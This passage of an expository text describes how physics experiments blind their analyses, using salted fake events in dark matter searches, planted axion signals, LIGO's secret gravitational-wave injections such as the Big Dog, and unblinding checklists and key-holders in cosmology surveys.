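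The number and energies of the fakes also have to be secret. *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (Akerib, Alsum and colleagues, 2016) describes fakes drawn from a mixture of two energy distributions. One falls off exponentially, as WIMP recoils would, and the other is flat up to a maximum energy. The physicists chose the steepness of the exponential, the maximum energy, the total rate and the share of each type at random within loose limits, and kept these values from the analysts. Someone outside the collaboration held the times of the fake events until the analysts had fixed their cuts, efficiencies and statistical models and formally asked for the list.

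LZ physicists also cap the number of fake events, based on the upper limit on WIMPs that LZ had already published (Brás 2025, *Latest results from the LUX ZEPLIN Experiment*). Without the cap, they could plant more fakes than there could still be real WIMP events, and analysts who saw that many candidates would know that most were planted.

### Two late cuts in LUX

LUX physicists did not blind their first search. *First results from the LUX dark matter experiment* (2013) reports that they used only a few cuts, which nearly all real signals would pass, to leave less room for bias. On 8 December 2014, three months into the next run, they began planting fake events, called salt, and they added on the order of 100. The first 31.82 of the run's 332 live days therefore contain no salt. The collaboration kept these days in the final result, though the analysts had seen the data without salt to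 guard against bias.

After removing the fakes, the analysts found two kinds of faulty event among the rest. In the first, about 80% of the light in the first flash had reached a single sensor at the edge of the top array. Light from the liquid would spread over more sensors, so this light had probably leaked in from outside the active region. In the second, the first flash was also concentrated at the top and lasted too long, as it would if a particle had deposited its energy in the gas. The analysts added a cut to remove each kind. They tuned both cuts only on calibration data, and each keeps more than 99% of real signals.

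These are good grounds for removing an event, and Akerib and colleagues disclose that they added the cuts after unblinding. Klein and Roodman accept late cuts that are justified and disclosed. But when the analysts decided to look for a fault in these events, they already knew that the events were real, not planted, and would weaken the limit.

The published result includes both cuts. For a WIMP 50 times as heavy as a proton, this run's limit is 4.2 expected signal events, which corresponds to a cross section (a measure of how likely a WIMP is to strike a proton or neutron) of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ square centimetres. Rejecting a single event can tighten a limit this low, as it could in the kaon searches. The cuts probably had a modest effect in LUX, because the analysts' fit gives little weight to events that look unlike a WIMP, but the paper does not give the limit without them.

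Salting is supposed to let analysts find such faults before the list is opened, but it didn't in this case. This may be because a few odd events are hard to notice among 100 fakes, or because analysts have less reason to investigate a strange event if they think it may be salt.

### Eight fakes in LUX-ZEPLIN

*Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure* (Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues, 2024) reports a cleaner unblinding, of data from 220 live days between March 2023 and April 2024. The key-holder planted eight fake events. The cuts removed one, and the collaboration learned which events were the other seven after fixing the cuts and the statistical models. Removing those seven left 1,220 real events, compared with the 1,210 ± 91 the background model predicted. The best fit had no WIMP events at any mass tested.

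Only seven of the 1,227 events were fake, but they were placed where a WIMP signal would appear. The analysts expected only about 0.2 nuclear recoils from neutrinos, none from neutrons, and 2.8 ± 0.6 chance pairings of unrelated flashes. While they were choosing cuts, the data therefore contained something like a weak signal, and they could not tell whether it was real. Cottle (2025) states that they did not change the model after removing the salt.

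LZ physicists used a second kind of salt in a search for lighter particles, reported in *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering* (Akerib, Al Musalhi and colleagues, 2025). The search covered recoils of only 1 to 6 keV, where neutrinos from the Sun produce nearly the same signal as a light WIMP. The original salt rarely fell at such low energies, so for the last 59% of the data the key-holder added fakes that imitated the neutrinos, at a rate that gave a 90% chance that zero to three would pass all cuts. Twenty events passed, one of them fake, and the other 19 gave evidence for solar neutrinos at 4.5 sigma. According to Uson (2026), the team again changed nothing in its model after opening the list.

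Fake events protect only against bias toward the signal they imitate. Physicists also searched LZ data for new particles that would strike electrons. *Search for New Physics via Low-Energy Electron Recoils* (2025) notes that all the fake events in those runs imitated nuclear recoils and that nobody made any for this search. Its analysts could therefore safely assume that any surplus of electron recoils was not planted.

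### XENON's masked region

In their first search, physicists on XENON1T, a similar xenon detector in Italy, hid the signal region instead. *First Dark Matter Search Results from the XENON1T Experiment* (2017) reports that they kept it hidden until they had fixed the cuts and the boundary of the usable xenon. They could still see 99% of the electron recoils, which fall mostly outside the region. They revealed the region in stages, starting with data from 4 of the 34.2 days, spread evenly over the search.

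For the next search, which collected a tonne-year of data, XENON1T's analysts masked the region and also planted an undisclosed number of fake events under the mask. The mask protects the analysis until the opening, and the fakes protect it afterwards, when analysts can see the candidates and may want to adjust something. XENON1T's analysts did make changes after the opening, and *Dark Matter Search Results from a One Tonne×Year Exposure of XENON1T* (2018) reports that they learned the number of fakes only once those changes were complete. There were two, both taken from neutron calibration data, and neither had prompted the scrutiny that followed the opening.

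Under this order, the blinding would have applied to LUX's late cuts, because the analysts would have written them without knowing which of the remaining events were real. This takes little extra work, but two fakes give only limited protection. If several of the remaining events are real, an analyst who rejects one is still probably rejecting a real event.

Some experiments can blind an analysis without hiding events or planting fake ones. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) gives the example of ANTARES, an undersea detector that looked for neutrinos from dark matter collecting in the Sun. Its physicists added a random amount to the recorded time of each event, so nobody could work out where the Sun had been. The paper describes masking, salting and this method but doesn't recommend one over another.

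### The planted axion

Physicists at the Axion Dark Matter Experiment (ADMX) look for the axion, another hypothetical dark matter particle, which is far lighter. Inside a metal cavity in a strong magnetic field, some axions should turn into microwaves at a frequency set by the axion's mass. Nobody knows the mass, so the team tunes the cavity through a range of frequencies and looks for a narrow peak. When one appears, they scan the same frequencies again, because most peaks are noise and don't reappear.

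The experimenters can imitate an axion by feeding a faint microwave signal into the cavity. The signal passes through the real receiver, much as LIGO's fake gravitational waves pass through the real detector. LUX instead added its fakes to the data after the detector had recorded it. *Axion Dark Matter eXperiment* (2020) describes the generator, which sits in a separate rack from the ordinary electronics and produces a signal about 500 hertz wide.

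In the run that introduced blind injection, a peak at 730.195 MHz reappeared in a rescan, but a smaller one at 730.186 MHz did not. According to *Extended Search for the Invisible Axion with the Axion Dark Matter Experiment* (2019), the team was preparing its next check when it learned that the first peak had been planted. The team then switched off the generator and rescanned the region, and the peak was gone.

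The next candidate, at 896.448 MHz, got further. *Search for "Invisible" Axion Dark Matter in the 3.3-4.2 μeV Mass Range* (2021) reports that the peak stayed at the same frequency when the team shifted the cavity's tuning and the band it was recording, which rules out many kinds of interference. The team then looked for the peak using a different field pattern, called TM011, in which the electric field points in opposite directions at the top and bottom of the cavity instead of the same direction. A real axion's contributions should cancel in this pattern, making the peak disappear, but it remained. The team concluded that the signal was not an axion and only then learned that it was a fake. The last test would have been to change the strength of the magnet, because the power from an axion should be proportional to the square of the magnetic field.

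The team reached the right answer without help, which is good evidence that its checks work. But a microwave signal fed in from outside cannot mimic an axion in the TM011 test, so the team can use a planted signal to rehearse only the steps before that test.

### Where the disguise can fail

A fake is useful only if the analysts cannot recognise it, and pulse shape is not the only possible clue. LUX made its fakes by joining two flashes from different events, and an expert might notice if the flashes implied different positions in the xenon. LUX gave each planted event a random identifier in the same format as the real ones and kept the library of fakes in a restricted database. An AI agent can read every field of every record, so it is more likely than a physicist looking at plots to find a clue that the experimenters overlooked.

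Analysts can also use the number of fakes to infer that some events are real. If they know that there are at most three fakes and they see five good candidates, at least two must be real. If the limit is ten, all five could be fake, but ten fakes may bury a real signal or make the analysts less curious about each event. Such deductions are harder when analysts know the rate only loosely, as LUX's did.

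Planted signals can also hide real ones. This is a small problem in xenon detectors, where the key-holder's list identifies each fake event exactly. In an axion search, a fake peak covers any real signal at the same frequency. In ADMX's first run, described in *Axion Dark Matter eXperiment* (2023), the injections were not blind, and the team immediately rescanned each affected region and used only the second scan. Physicists on HAYSTAC, an axion search at Yale, cut out the data around each of the ten signals they injected.

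Analysts might discard a real event because they think it is a fake. To prevent this, nobody may remove an event on suspicion, and every event that passes the cuts stays in the data until the list of fakes is opened. But this rule does not ensure that anyone investigates a real event in time.

The fraction of fake events that survives the cuts also tests how well the cuts keep real signals, but a handful of fakes is a weak test. In LZ, seven of eight survived, or 88%, which agreed with the efficiency that the analysts had estimated separately. With so few fakes, that count is also compatible with a true efficiency anywhere from about 53% to 99% at 90% confidence. The single survivor in the low-energy search is even weaker evidence. If an analyst's cuts really keep 90% of signals, five or fewer of eight fakes would survive only about 4% of the time. Eight fakes can therefore reveal a gross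 error in the cuts, but not that an analyst has found reasons to reject one event too many.

Planting more fakes would help measure the efficiency, and CDMSlite's analysts had 393, of which 105 remained in the signal region after the cuts. *The HAYSTAC Axion Search Analysis Procedure* (2017) explains that measuring sensitivity with injected signals would have meant filling the spectrum with them, so the team used its ten only to check that a faint signal would come through at all. Three of the ten were 2.5 times weaker than intended because of a miscalculation. Physicists who need a precise efficiency usually measure it openly, on calibration data or with simulated signals added in software. For its first run, ADMX's team added 25,000 simulated signals to the recorded data, far more than anyone could plant in secret.

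## Secret injected signals in gravitational-wave searches

LUX and LZ physicists plant several small fakes in their data so that nobody can be sure about any single event. Gravitational-wave physicists planted very few, because they wanted to learn whether a collaboration of hundreds of people would find a real signal, believe it and describe it correctly. A blind injection adds a fake signal but leaves all the data in view, whereas an offset or a mask hides real information from the analysts. An injection tests every step from the detector to the vote on a discovery paper, but it does little to stop analysts from biasing a measured value.

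### Moving a mirror

A gravitational wave is a ripple in space that stretches distances in one direction while squeezing them in the other. The two LIGO detectors, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana, each have two 4-kilometre arms at right angles, with mirrors hanging at the ends. A laser compares the lengths of the arms. Physicists express the strength of a wave as strain, the difference between the two arms' changes in length divided by the arm length. Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, has 3-kilometre arms.

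To fake a wave, a small team calculates the strain a chosen source would cause, converts it into a force and pushes a mirror. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes the equipment. Pushing one mirror is enough, because a control system holds the average length of the arms constant and shortens one arm when the other grows. LIGO's early detectors pushed on magnets attached to the mirrors. Since December 2015 the physicists have used an extra laser, whose light presses on the mirror with a force that varies with its brightness. In 2010 the push moved the mirror by about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, or roughly 2.5 parts in 10²² of the arm length.

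A real wave exerts no such force on the mirrors, but Biwer and colleagues say the difference matters only at high frequencies. The fake signal then passes through the control system, light sensors, calibration and search software, as a real signal would. Physicists also use software to add fake signals to the recorded data to measure a search's efficiency, as ADMX's team did, and they move the mirrors a few times to check that the software fakes are realistic.

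A gravitational wave reaches each detector at a slightly different time, and its strength and sign there depend on where the source is in the sky. A team injecting a fake signal has to reproduce these differences. Most injections are open, and a flag in the data marks them. For a blind injection, the team leaves out the flag.

### How often noise imitates a signal

The detectors produce *glitches*, short bursts caused by faults or disturbances, and no formula predicts how often a loud one will occur. Physicists therefore look for signals that appear in at least two detectors at nearly the same time. A gravitational wave reaches the Hanford and Livingston detectors at most about 10 milliseconds apart, the time light takes to travel between them. Some glitches will still coincide by chance, and physicists measure how often by shifting one detector's data in time relative to the other's.

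Suppose both detectors have run for 0.1 year and the search has found a candidate with a loudness of 12. The physicists shift Livingston's record by 5 seconds and search again. No wave could reach the two sites 5 seconds apart, so any match must be an accident. They repeat this with shifts of 10 seconds, 15 seconds and so on. A hundred shifts give them the equivalent of 10 years of data with no real coincidences. If two accidental matches are at least as loud as the candidate, the *false alarm rate* is one in 5 years, and the chance of such an accident in the real 0.1 year is about 2%. If no match is that loud, they know only that the rate is probably below about one in 10 years.

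Shifted data also work like a sideband, because analysts can study the noise without seeing any true coincidences. *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO* (Weinstein, 2017) describes how analysts look for glitches in the shifted data, trace them with seismometers, microphones and other sensors, and decide which stretches of data to discard. They finish tuning before they look at the unshifted coincidences.

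This blinding is incomplete. Software flags promising events within minutes and people examine them at once, because any light from a merger may fade within hours. Weinstein, a LIGO physicist, concedes that a purist would not call this a truly blind analysis. Blind injections partly made up for this, because analysts who saw a candidate early couldn't be sure that it was real.

### The Equinox event

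LIGO and Virgo held their first blind injection challenge during a joint run in 2007. According to *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), the organisers would add a few fake signals, or possibly none, and tell the analysts only after the search whether they had added any.

The team planted the best-known fake signal on 22 September 2007, close to the autumn equinox. *Gravitational-Wave Detection using Multivariate Analysis* (2013), which uses this "Equinox event" as a test case, notes that the signal went into the LIGO detectors but not into Virgo. The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent many years among gravitational-wave physicists, recounts their arguments over the event in *Gravity's Ghost* (2011), paying close attention to the statistics because a false alarm rate also depends on the trials factor. The physicists did not agree that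 they had enough evidence for a detection, and first reached that agreement with a later fake.

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) describes a search for merging stars in which the organisers made a blind injection while the ground at Livingston was shaking. The analysts had a rule that discarded such periods, so the fake signal was missing from their main list of candidates. They had planned to check the discarded periods for strong signals too, but the organisers revealed the injection first. When the discarded periods were included, the fake signal was the only significant event, but the analysts already knew what it was when they investigated it, so this part of the test was not blind.

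### The Big Dog

The collaborations repeated the exercise in their next run, in 2009 and 2010. Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, an insiders' account by Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, says the injection team had about five people. Many senior managers did not know what the team had done. The team kept a record in data channels that everyone else had promised not to open.

On 16 September 2010, at 06:42 UTC, a strong signal appeared in both LIGO detectors. An automated message woke Kanner, then a graduate student on call. His plots showed a *chirp*, the rising tone that two dense stars should produce as they spiral together. Nobody had seen one outside simulations. Nine people in the United States and Italy, who described the signal in their log as "Exciting!!!!!", discussed it for about 30 minutes and then alerted the telescopes.

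The signal's rough position was in the constellation Canis Major, so people named the event the Big Dog. *The Big Dog "GW event"!* (Fairhurst, 2012) puts the uncertainty in that position at more than 160 square degrees, about 800 times the area of the full Moon. The software that chose where to look gave priority to patches of sky that contained nearby galaxies. Four sets of robotic telescopes and the Swift X-ray satellite took images, but they could cover only part of the area. The Zadko telescope in Australia, for example, could photograph at most five fields of 0.15 square degrees each. Astronomers found no new source of light they could connect with the signal.

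Several groups also measured the signal's strength. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio in each detector. Physicists usually consider an event a candidate if this ratio is at least 8 in each of two detectors. Virgo was about four times less sensitive than the LIGO detectors, so a faint signal there was unsurprising.

| Analysis | Hanford | Livingston | Virgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search using predicted merger waveforms | 15 | 10 | below 5.5 |
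| Search for bursts of any shape | 13.8 | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| Measurement of the source, after unblinding | 11 | 9.8 | 4.1 |

The merger search found the signal easily, but the burst searches had trouble. A loud glitch had occurred at Livingston 9 seconds earlier. Hayama (2011), in *Blind Injection Studies in LVC*, reports that the glitch upset one method's estimate of the noise and drew a second method away from the signal, so both missed it. A third burst search did not count the event as a detection because its false alarm rate, one in 3.27 years, was above the search's limit of one in 8 years.

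### One in 7,000 years

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports a far lower false alarm rate from the merger search. The analysts first tried 100 time shifts and found no accidental match as loud as the candidate among events of similar mass, which showed only that the rate was below about one in 23 years. They then took four months of data around the event and used every possible shift in steps of 5 seconds, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of noise. This total grows with the square of the length of the data, because longer data also allows more shifts. Two detectors that both run for 65 days would allow about 1.1 million such shifts, enough to produce 200,000 years of noise.

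In those 200,000 years the analysts found five matches at least as loud as the candidate, or one in 40,000 years. They had searched three ranges of mass and two combinations of detectors, so they multiplied the rate by a trials factor of six, which gave about one in 7,000 years. The chance of such an accident in the 0.47 years of data was 7 in 100,000, or about 3.8 sigma, so the Big Dog fell short of the five-sigma threshold.

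All five matches paired the candidate's own signal at Hanford with a glitch at Livingston. Physicists call such matches "little dogs". If the signal is real, it doesn't belong in an estimate of the noise. But the analysts can leave it out only if they have already decided it is real, which Weinstein considers a dangerous form of unblinding. When they left out the 8 seconds around the event, they found no accidental match as loud, and the rate fell to less than one in 200,000 years before they applied the factor of six. Weinstein sees no correct answer and recommends calculating the rate both ways. In 2010 the analysts quoted the higher rate.

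A low rate of accidental coincidences doesn't rule out a disturbance that reaches both sites, so the analysts checked seismometers, magnetometers, microphones and radio receivers. They found nothing that could explain the event. They also removed the earlier glitch from the data and repeated the analysis, and the signal remained.

### The envelope in Arcadia

The physicists spent six months on these checks and on a paper. They argued over whether its title should call the event a detection, a discovery or evidence, and settled on "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves from a Black Hole Binary Coalescence". An independent committee reviewed the work. About 300 people then met in Arcadia, California, on 14 March 2011, and another 100 joined by video. *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, by the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, reports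 a unanimous vote that the evidence was good enough to announce a first detection.

Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, had carried a sealed envelope in his pocket throughout those months. The physicists had already opened the champagne when he opened the envelope and told them that the Big Dog was a fake.

The vote was a realistic rehearsal, but it differed somewhat from a vote on a real discovery because everyone knew that the event might be fake and that the envelope would reveal this before the paper reached a journal. Someone with doubts could vote yes at little risk, since the mistake would not be published if the event turned out to be planted.

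The collaboration had found the signal, but the details of the planted source looked wrong. The fake imitated a neutron star falling into a black hole, not two black holes, and its intended position was far from Canis Major. Within hours the physicists traced much of the mismatch to the injection itself, because the team had used old software. Aasi, Abadie and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals*, list three problems:

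- The injected waveform used an older approximation to Einstein's equations, and before unblinding the analysts had not tried matching the signal with waveforms of that kind. This gave them the wrong ratio between the two masses.
- The signal had the wrong sign at Hanford and Livingston relative to Virgo, which distorted the estimates of the source's position and distance.
- A software bug set one term of the waveform to zero.

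According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, the sign error was in one detector instead of two. The two versions are nearly equivalent because only the relative sign affects the position, so reversing both LIGO signals has the same effect on it as reversing Virgo's alone.

The planted objects were 24.81 and 1.74 times as massive as the Sun, a ratio of about 14 to 1, but Fairhurst's summary of the blind analysis gives a ratio between 1 and 4. The analysts did correctly measure the chirp mass, the combination of the two masses that mainly controls how quickly the tone rises. They put it between 4.4 and 5.2 solar masses, and the true value was about 5.0. They also correctly concluded that the heavier object was spinning fast. Once Aasi and colleagues corrected the sign and used the older type of waveform, their analysis gave the right masses.

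The sign error did more harm than an obvious mistake would have, because nobody could see it in the data. Before unblinding, the analysts had concluded that the weak signal in Virgo agreed with the signals in the LIGO detectors, because a wrong position in the sky fit all three. Whoever plants a signal therefore has to check it as carefully as the analysts check their own work, or the analysts will be penalised for someone else's mistake.

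### Was it injected?

On 14 September 2015, almost exactly five years later, LIGO's new, more sensitive detectors recorded GW150914, the first real gravitational wave ever detected. It came from two black holes merging about 1.3 billion light-years away. Many physicists first wondered whether somebody had planted it. Keith Riles of the University of Michigan assumed a colleague had made an injection and forgotten to flag it. When that colleague said he had made no injection, Riles decided the blind injection team must have run a test (Riles, in *New Territory*).

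The observing run had not officially started, and the physicists had agreed not to make blind injections during the preparations. Mike Landry, a member of the 2010 injection team, told a conference call around noon that there had been no injection, and Weinstein asked him to confirm it. At Hanford, Landry greeted a visiting colleague with "we didn't do anything!" (Lazzarini, in *Memories of 14 September 2015*). The physicists still checked the channel that would have recorded a blind injection and found nothing.

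They also had to rule out an accident or sabotage. LIGO (2015), in *LIGO Instrument Report in connection with GW150914*, describes the checks:

- Engineers examined every digital input through which someone could accidentally have moved a mirror, for 10 seconds on either side of the event. They found only the steady test signals that they expected.
- They followed the signal through the control system. Its shape at each point showed that it had entered before the electronics digitised the light sensors' output, as a real wave would.
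- They considered someone altering the recorded data. That person would have had to add a correctly modified version of the signal to more than 20 channels without leaving a trace.
- They calculated that a laser shone at a mirror from outside would need about 1 watt of varying power, far more than a laser pointer.

These checks could have missed only a signal fed into the test sockets on the front panel of a device that pushes on a mirror at each site, where the monitors were not sensitive enough to detect it. The best evidence against such an injection is that inspectors found nothing plugged in, but they reached Livingston on 22 September and Hanford on 29 September, eight and fifteen days after the event. Card readers on the doors at Hanford would also have recorded anyone entering. A saboteur would still have had to produce matching signals at two sites about 3,000 kilometres apart, using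 equipment that differed between them. Weinstein recalls that the physicists themselves couldn't work out how to hide such an injection.

Noise was easier to rule out as the source than it had been for the Big Dog. Weinstein puts the probability of noise producing a similar signal by chance at less than 2 in 10 million, which is more than five sigma. The analysts needed about 10 days of data for this estimate. They could shift one detector's data relative to the other's in steps of 0.1 seconds, and 10 days allow nearly 9 million such shifts, equivalent to more than 200,000 years of noise.

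If the wave had arrived a few days later, after the official start, Landry might have had to keep silent under the old rules. The physicists would then have had to analyse the first real detection without knowing, until the envelope was opened, whether the signal had been injected.

### Why the blind injections stopped

Hundreds of people in the collaborations spent six months working on the Big Dog. Partners also used telescope time to look for a counterpart that could not exist, though this was only a small part of the time they spent following up alerts. *First Searches for Optical Counterparts to Gravitational-wave Candidate Events* (2013) reports that telescopes followed up four alerts in the autumn of 2010, and the other three were not convincing signals either. Noise should produce an event like the one on 26 September about once every 44 days, and the detectors had run together for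 52 days.

The possibility of a fake signal also changed how people treated a candidate. Weinstein describes the temptation to assume that an event is probably an injection and go to bed. But he and Kanner think the uncertainty reduced bias. People who thought the detectors were too insensitive to see a wave had to accept that the candidate might be real, and people eager for a discovery had to accept that it might be fake. This is plausible, but the collaborations couldn't measure the effect because they had no comparison group working without possible injections.

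Other benefits are easier to document. The physicists agreed for the first time on how much evidence would be enough, and in 2015 they reused the checklist and committee structure from 2010. O'Shaughnessy, who helped lead the review of the source measurements, reports in *Big Dig* (2013) that the exercise also exposed weaknesses in the burst searches and led to shared software for measuring a source's properties. The collaborations later released the data containing the fake so that others could practise on it. Kanner and Weinstein credit the drill with the calm of the first days after GW150914. The drill did not make publication much faster, since the physicists took five months to announce the real wave.

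In 2010 the collaborations also planted a fake signal that imitated a spinning neutron star. Hayama reports that the organisers revealed it before the analysis of that data had finished, as they had done with the merger injection of 2007. Existing software could not find the signal without changes, because it lasted only about 20 days. Analysts found it by searching a narrow range of frequencies after they knew where to look.

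Biwer and colleagues wrote in December 2016 that nobody had made blind injections in the first run of the new detectors, which began in September 2015, and that the collaboration had no plans to make any in later runs. Blind injections had lost much of their purpose by then, because each real event exercised the whole procedure. The detectors had picked up a probable second merger on 12 October 2015 and another clear one in late December. Fake signals would also have wasted the time of astronomers who now had real sources to look for.

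Physicists still test their searches by moving the mirrors, but they now do it openly. After GW150914, they injected similar signals to see whether the software would recover them correctly. *Open data from the first and second observing runs of Advanced LIGO* (2019) describes markers that outside researchers can use to find stretches of data free of injections.

Analysts can also blind themselves to an injection that isn't secret. In LIGO's third observing run, physicists added two signals that imitated a spinning neutron star orbiting another star. In *Investigating Hardware Injections in LIGO O3 Data*, Tau and Whelan (2025) searched for them as they would for a real source, over a range of possible orbits about as wide as the uncertainty in a real search, and confidently detected one of the two.

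## Freezing the analysis and deciding to unblind

LIGO and Virgo physicists opened their envelope only after six months of checks, an internal review and a unanimous vote. Teams that hide a signal region or an offset need a similar procedure, because they have to decide that an analysis is finished without seeing whether its answer looks sensible. Brieden and colleagues consider this decision the step most open to bias. Because a blind team can't judge by the answer, it has to write down other criteria in advance.

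### From the plan to the sign-off

The usual order is a written plan, tests on simulated data, an internal note, questions from reviewers, a checklist and a formal approval. The DES collaboration followed most of these steps when it used its first year of data to study galaxy clusters. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (To, Krause and colleagues, 2020) lists the rules the team set for itself. The team made nearly all its analysis choices on simulated surveys and fixed the allowed range of every parameter before unblinding. Its software shifted the cosmological parameters by random amounts before saving them.

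They also chose in advance the statistic that would measure any disagreement with Planck's results. Several exist, and a team that picked one after unblinding could make the same disagreement look larger or smaller. The statistic chosen in advance gave 1.4 sigma.

The team would unblind only when it had met three conditions:

- The software had to recover the correct cosmology from synthetic data for which the team knew the answer.
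- DES internal reviewers and the relevant working groups had to approve the analysis of the simulated surveys.
- Three internal reviewers had to agree explicitly that the analysis was ready, after the team had shown them the measurements, the analysis choices, the simulated analyses and the blinding strategy.

The team also tested the real data while blind. In 3 of 11 simulations, the bias in how the software selects clusters changed with redshift, so the team let the bias vary with redshift in the fit. It also reran the fit with a correction for uneven observing conditions. Neither change noticeably shifted the blinded result. The team acknowledges that the blinding was incomplete, because earlier DES papers had already published the cluster counts and one of the galaxy measurements unblinded.

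These conditions catch different mistakes. Synthetic data can expose an error in the code, but if the analysts build the same wrong assumption into the simulation and the fit, the software will still recover the values they simulated. Reviewers may question the assumption, though they depend on what the team shows them.

DESI, the galaxy survey that blinds its data by altering redshifts, describes its decision in less detail. Andrade and colleagues report that DESI unblinded each set of results once the analysis had reached agreed milestones on the blinded catalogues. Many of those milestones were tests they had already run on simulations and on doubly blinded real data, but they list no numerical thresholds for the decision. They also kept the secret dark-energy values out of their paper, because some DESI analyses were still blind and all the galaxy analyses shared the same values. Anyone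 who compared the blinded and true sizes of the ruler could have estimated those values and used them to unblind the growth rate. A collaboration that unblinds its results in stages therefore needs either a separate secret for each stage or a rule against releasing anything that could reveal the shared secret before the last stage is unblinded.

At the LHC, thousands of people may sign a paper, and approval takes more steps. CMS analysts describe every cut, background estimate and uncertainty in an internal note. They present the analysis to the physics group responsible for that kind of measurement while the signal region is still closed. A review committee from outside the analysis team reads the note and sends questions. The group and the committee usually both have to agree before the analysts open the region. The analysts then present the result for further approval, and the whole collaboration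 can comment on the draft paper before it goes to a journal. These later steps catch mistakes that the earlier reviewers missed, but the people asking questions have already seen the result.

### A checklist with numbers

The most explicit checklist comes from DECADE, the weak-lensing survey that reused images from many other projects. Anbajagane and colleagues published their requirements and the result for each one. The *p-value* in the last row is the chance that random noise alone would produce a fit at least that poor.

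| Check | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy shapes | No significant traces of telescope blurring or image quality, and no patterns that lensing cannot cause | Passed |
| Galaxy distances | Two methods of estimating them agree | Passed |
| 46 subsets of the data, split by observing conditions or galaxy properties | Each agrees with the full result within 3 sigma | All within 2 sigma, most within 1 |
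| Fit without one of the four distance groups | S8 changes by less than 3 sigma | Changes of about 1 sigma or less |
| Quality of the best fit | p-value above 0.0015 | About 0.02 |

Some of these thresholds were generous. The team measured a change in S8 by dividing it by the combined error bar of the two results, as if they were independent. If both error bars are 0.03, the combined error bar is 0.042, so S8 could change by almost 0.13 and still pass. That is three times the gap between DECADE's final value and Planck's. But a fit without one distance group still uses most of the same data, so the two results should agree far more closely than independent ones would. Anbajagane and colleagues say they realised this after unblinding. The actual changes were small enough to pass a much stricter test.

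A result can pass a checklist and still worry the team. DECADE's fit had a rather high chi-squared of 264.7 for 220 data points. While still blind, the analysts traced the excess to three of the ten pairings of distance groups. Removing those three moved the result by only 0.24 sigma, so they decided chance could explain the excess and kept the data.

The DECADE team also had to choose between two models of how neighbouring galaxies line up for reasons other than lensing. The choice moved the cosmological parameters by about 1.3 sigma, and the simpler model gave a higher S8. They chose the more flexible model, partly because the simpler one fitted worse. An analyst who knew that DECADE's S8 was below Planck's could have found reasons to prefer the simpler model, but the blinding hid that comparison from the team.

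Teams can also let simulations set the thresholds. Gomes and colleagues, who added triplets of galaxy shapes to a DES analysis based on pairs, ran their software on 50 simulated datasets with random noise. They required three quantities from the real data to fall within the simulated range:

- the chi-squared
- the shift in the cosmological parameters when they added the triplets
- the gain in precision from adding them

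The chi-squared for the real data was 87.3, compared with an average of 73.3 in the simulations, and 14% of the simulations gave a higher value. This method automatically accounts for the overlap between the two analyses, because each simulated dataset has the same overlap. But 50 simulations are too few to distinguish a probability of 1% from one of 0.1%.

### Who holds the key

Someone has to keep the blinding key until the team has met its conditions for unblinding, and KiDS gives this job to an outsider. In *KiDS+VIKING-450* (2018), the analysts worked with three versions of the galaxies' estimated distances, two of them altered. To save computing time, they left a few minor changes until after unblinding, such as a longer run of the final fit. They told the key-holder about these changes before learning which version was real, so that an outsider could confirm the changes had been planned.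 They report that the changes did not affect the results.

An outsider has no stake in the answer and does not attend the analysts' meetings, where a careless remark could reveal it. But an outsider may know the data less well and alter it incorrectly, and the analysts would then mistake the error for a fault in the instrument.

The members of a small committee can check one another's work, and the secret isn't lost if one of them falls ill or leaves. They can still make mistakes, as LIGO's injection with the wrong sign showed. A committee from inside the collaboration also works with the analysts every day, and each additional member could accidentally reveal something. Muon g-2 combined the two approaches by using two outside key-holders, and losing one envelope would not have ruined the data.

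Encryption, which the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey uses, protects against accidental unblinding, such as when an analyst opens the wrong file. In a typical scheme, a program draws the secret number, encrypts it with the key-holder's public key and stores only the encrypted version with the data. Only the key-holder's private key can decrypt it, and even the key-holder need not look at the number before unblinding. If the key-holder loses the private key, the team has to go back to the original data.

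Encryption does not help if the analysts can reach the true data another way. DECADE altered its data vector but not its catalogue of galaxy shapes, so any team member could have recalculated the true vector from the catalogue. The team left the catalogue unaltered so that it could investigate oddities in its mixed set of images, and it judged that a small group was unlikely to unblind itself by accident.

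Analysts sometimes unblind themselves by accident. *UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026), the analysis of a survey of the northern sky, discloses that its cosmology papers' lead authors inadvertently saw the true result in the final stages of the project. They state that this knowledge did not influence any analysis choice. Readers can't verify that, but because the team disclosed the accident, they can take it into account.

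Analysts may also believe they have worked out the secret. *KiDS-1000 Cosmology* (2020), which combined galaxy shapes with galaxy positions, reports that two private suspicions arose within the team about which of its three catalogues was real. Those who held them kept them to themselves. Both guesses were wrong, one for each of the two altered catalogues. Had they discussed their guesses, others might have begun to treat one catalogue as the real one.

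### The opening

The UNIONS team wrote three versions of its results section and figures before unblinding, so afterwards it only had to choose the right version and finish the manuscript. This practice leaves little time for second thoughts about the analysis and makes authors consider in advance how they would explain each possible answer.

Some teams unblind their results in stages. For the first DES measurement from galaxy shapes, described in *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2017), the analysts hid the true shapes and avoided any comparison with theory. When they needed to check that two catalogues of shapes agreed, they plotted the results with the axes and values removed. They unblinded the catalogues first and the cosmological parameters later. Between the two stages, they approved several small updates and fixed some bugs in how one catalogue handled faulty images, so they could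 show that they had made these changes before seeing the parameters.

Comparisons with public results are harder to hide. The KiDS-1000 team left its test of agreement with Planck until after unblinding because everyone on the team already knew Planck's values.

### What changed after unblinding

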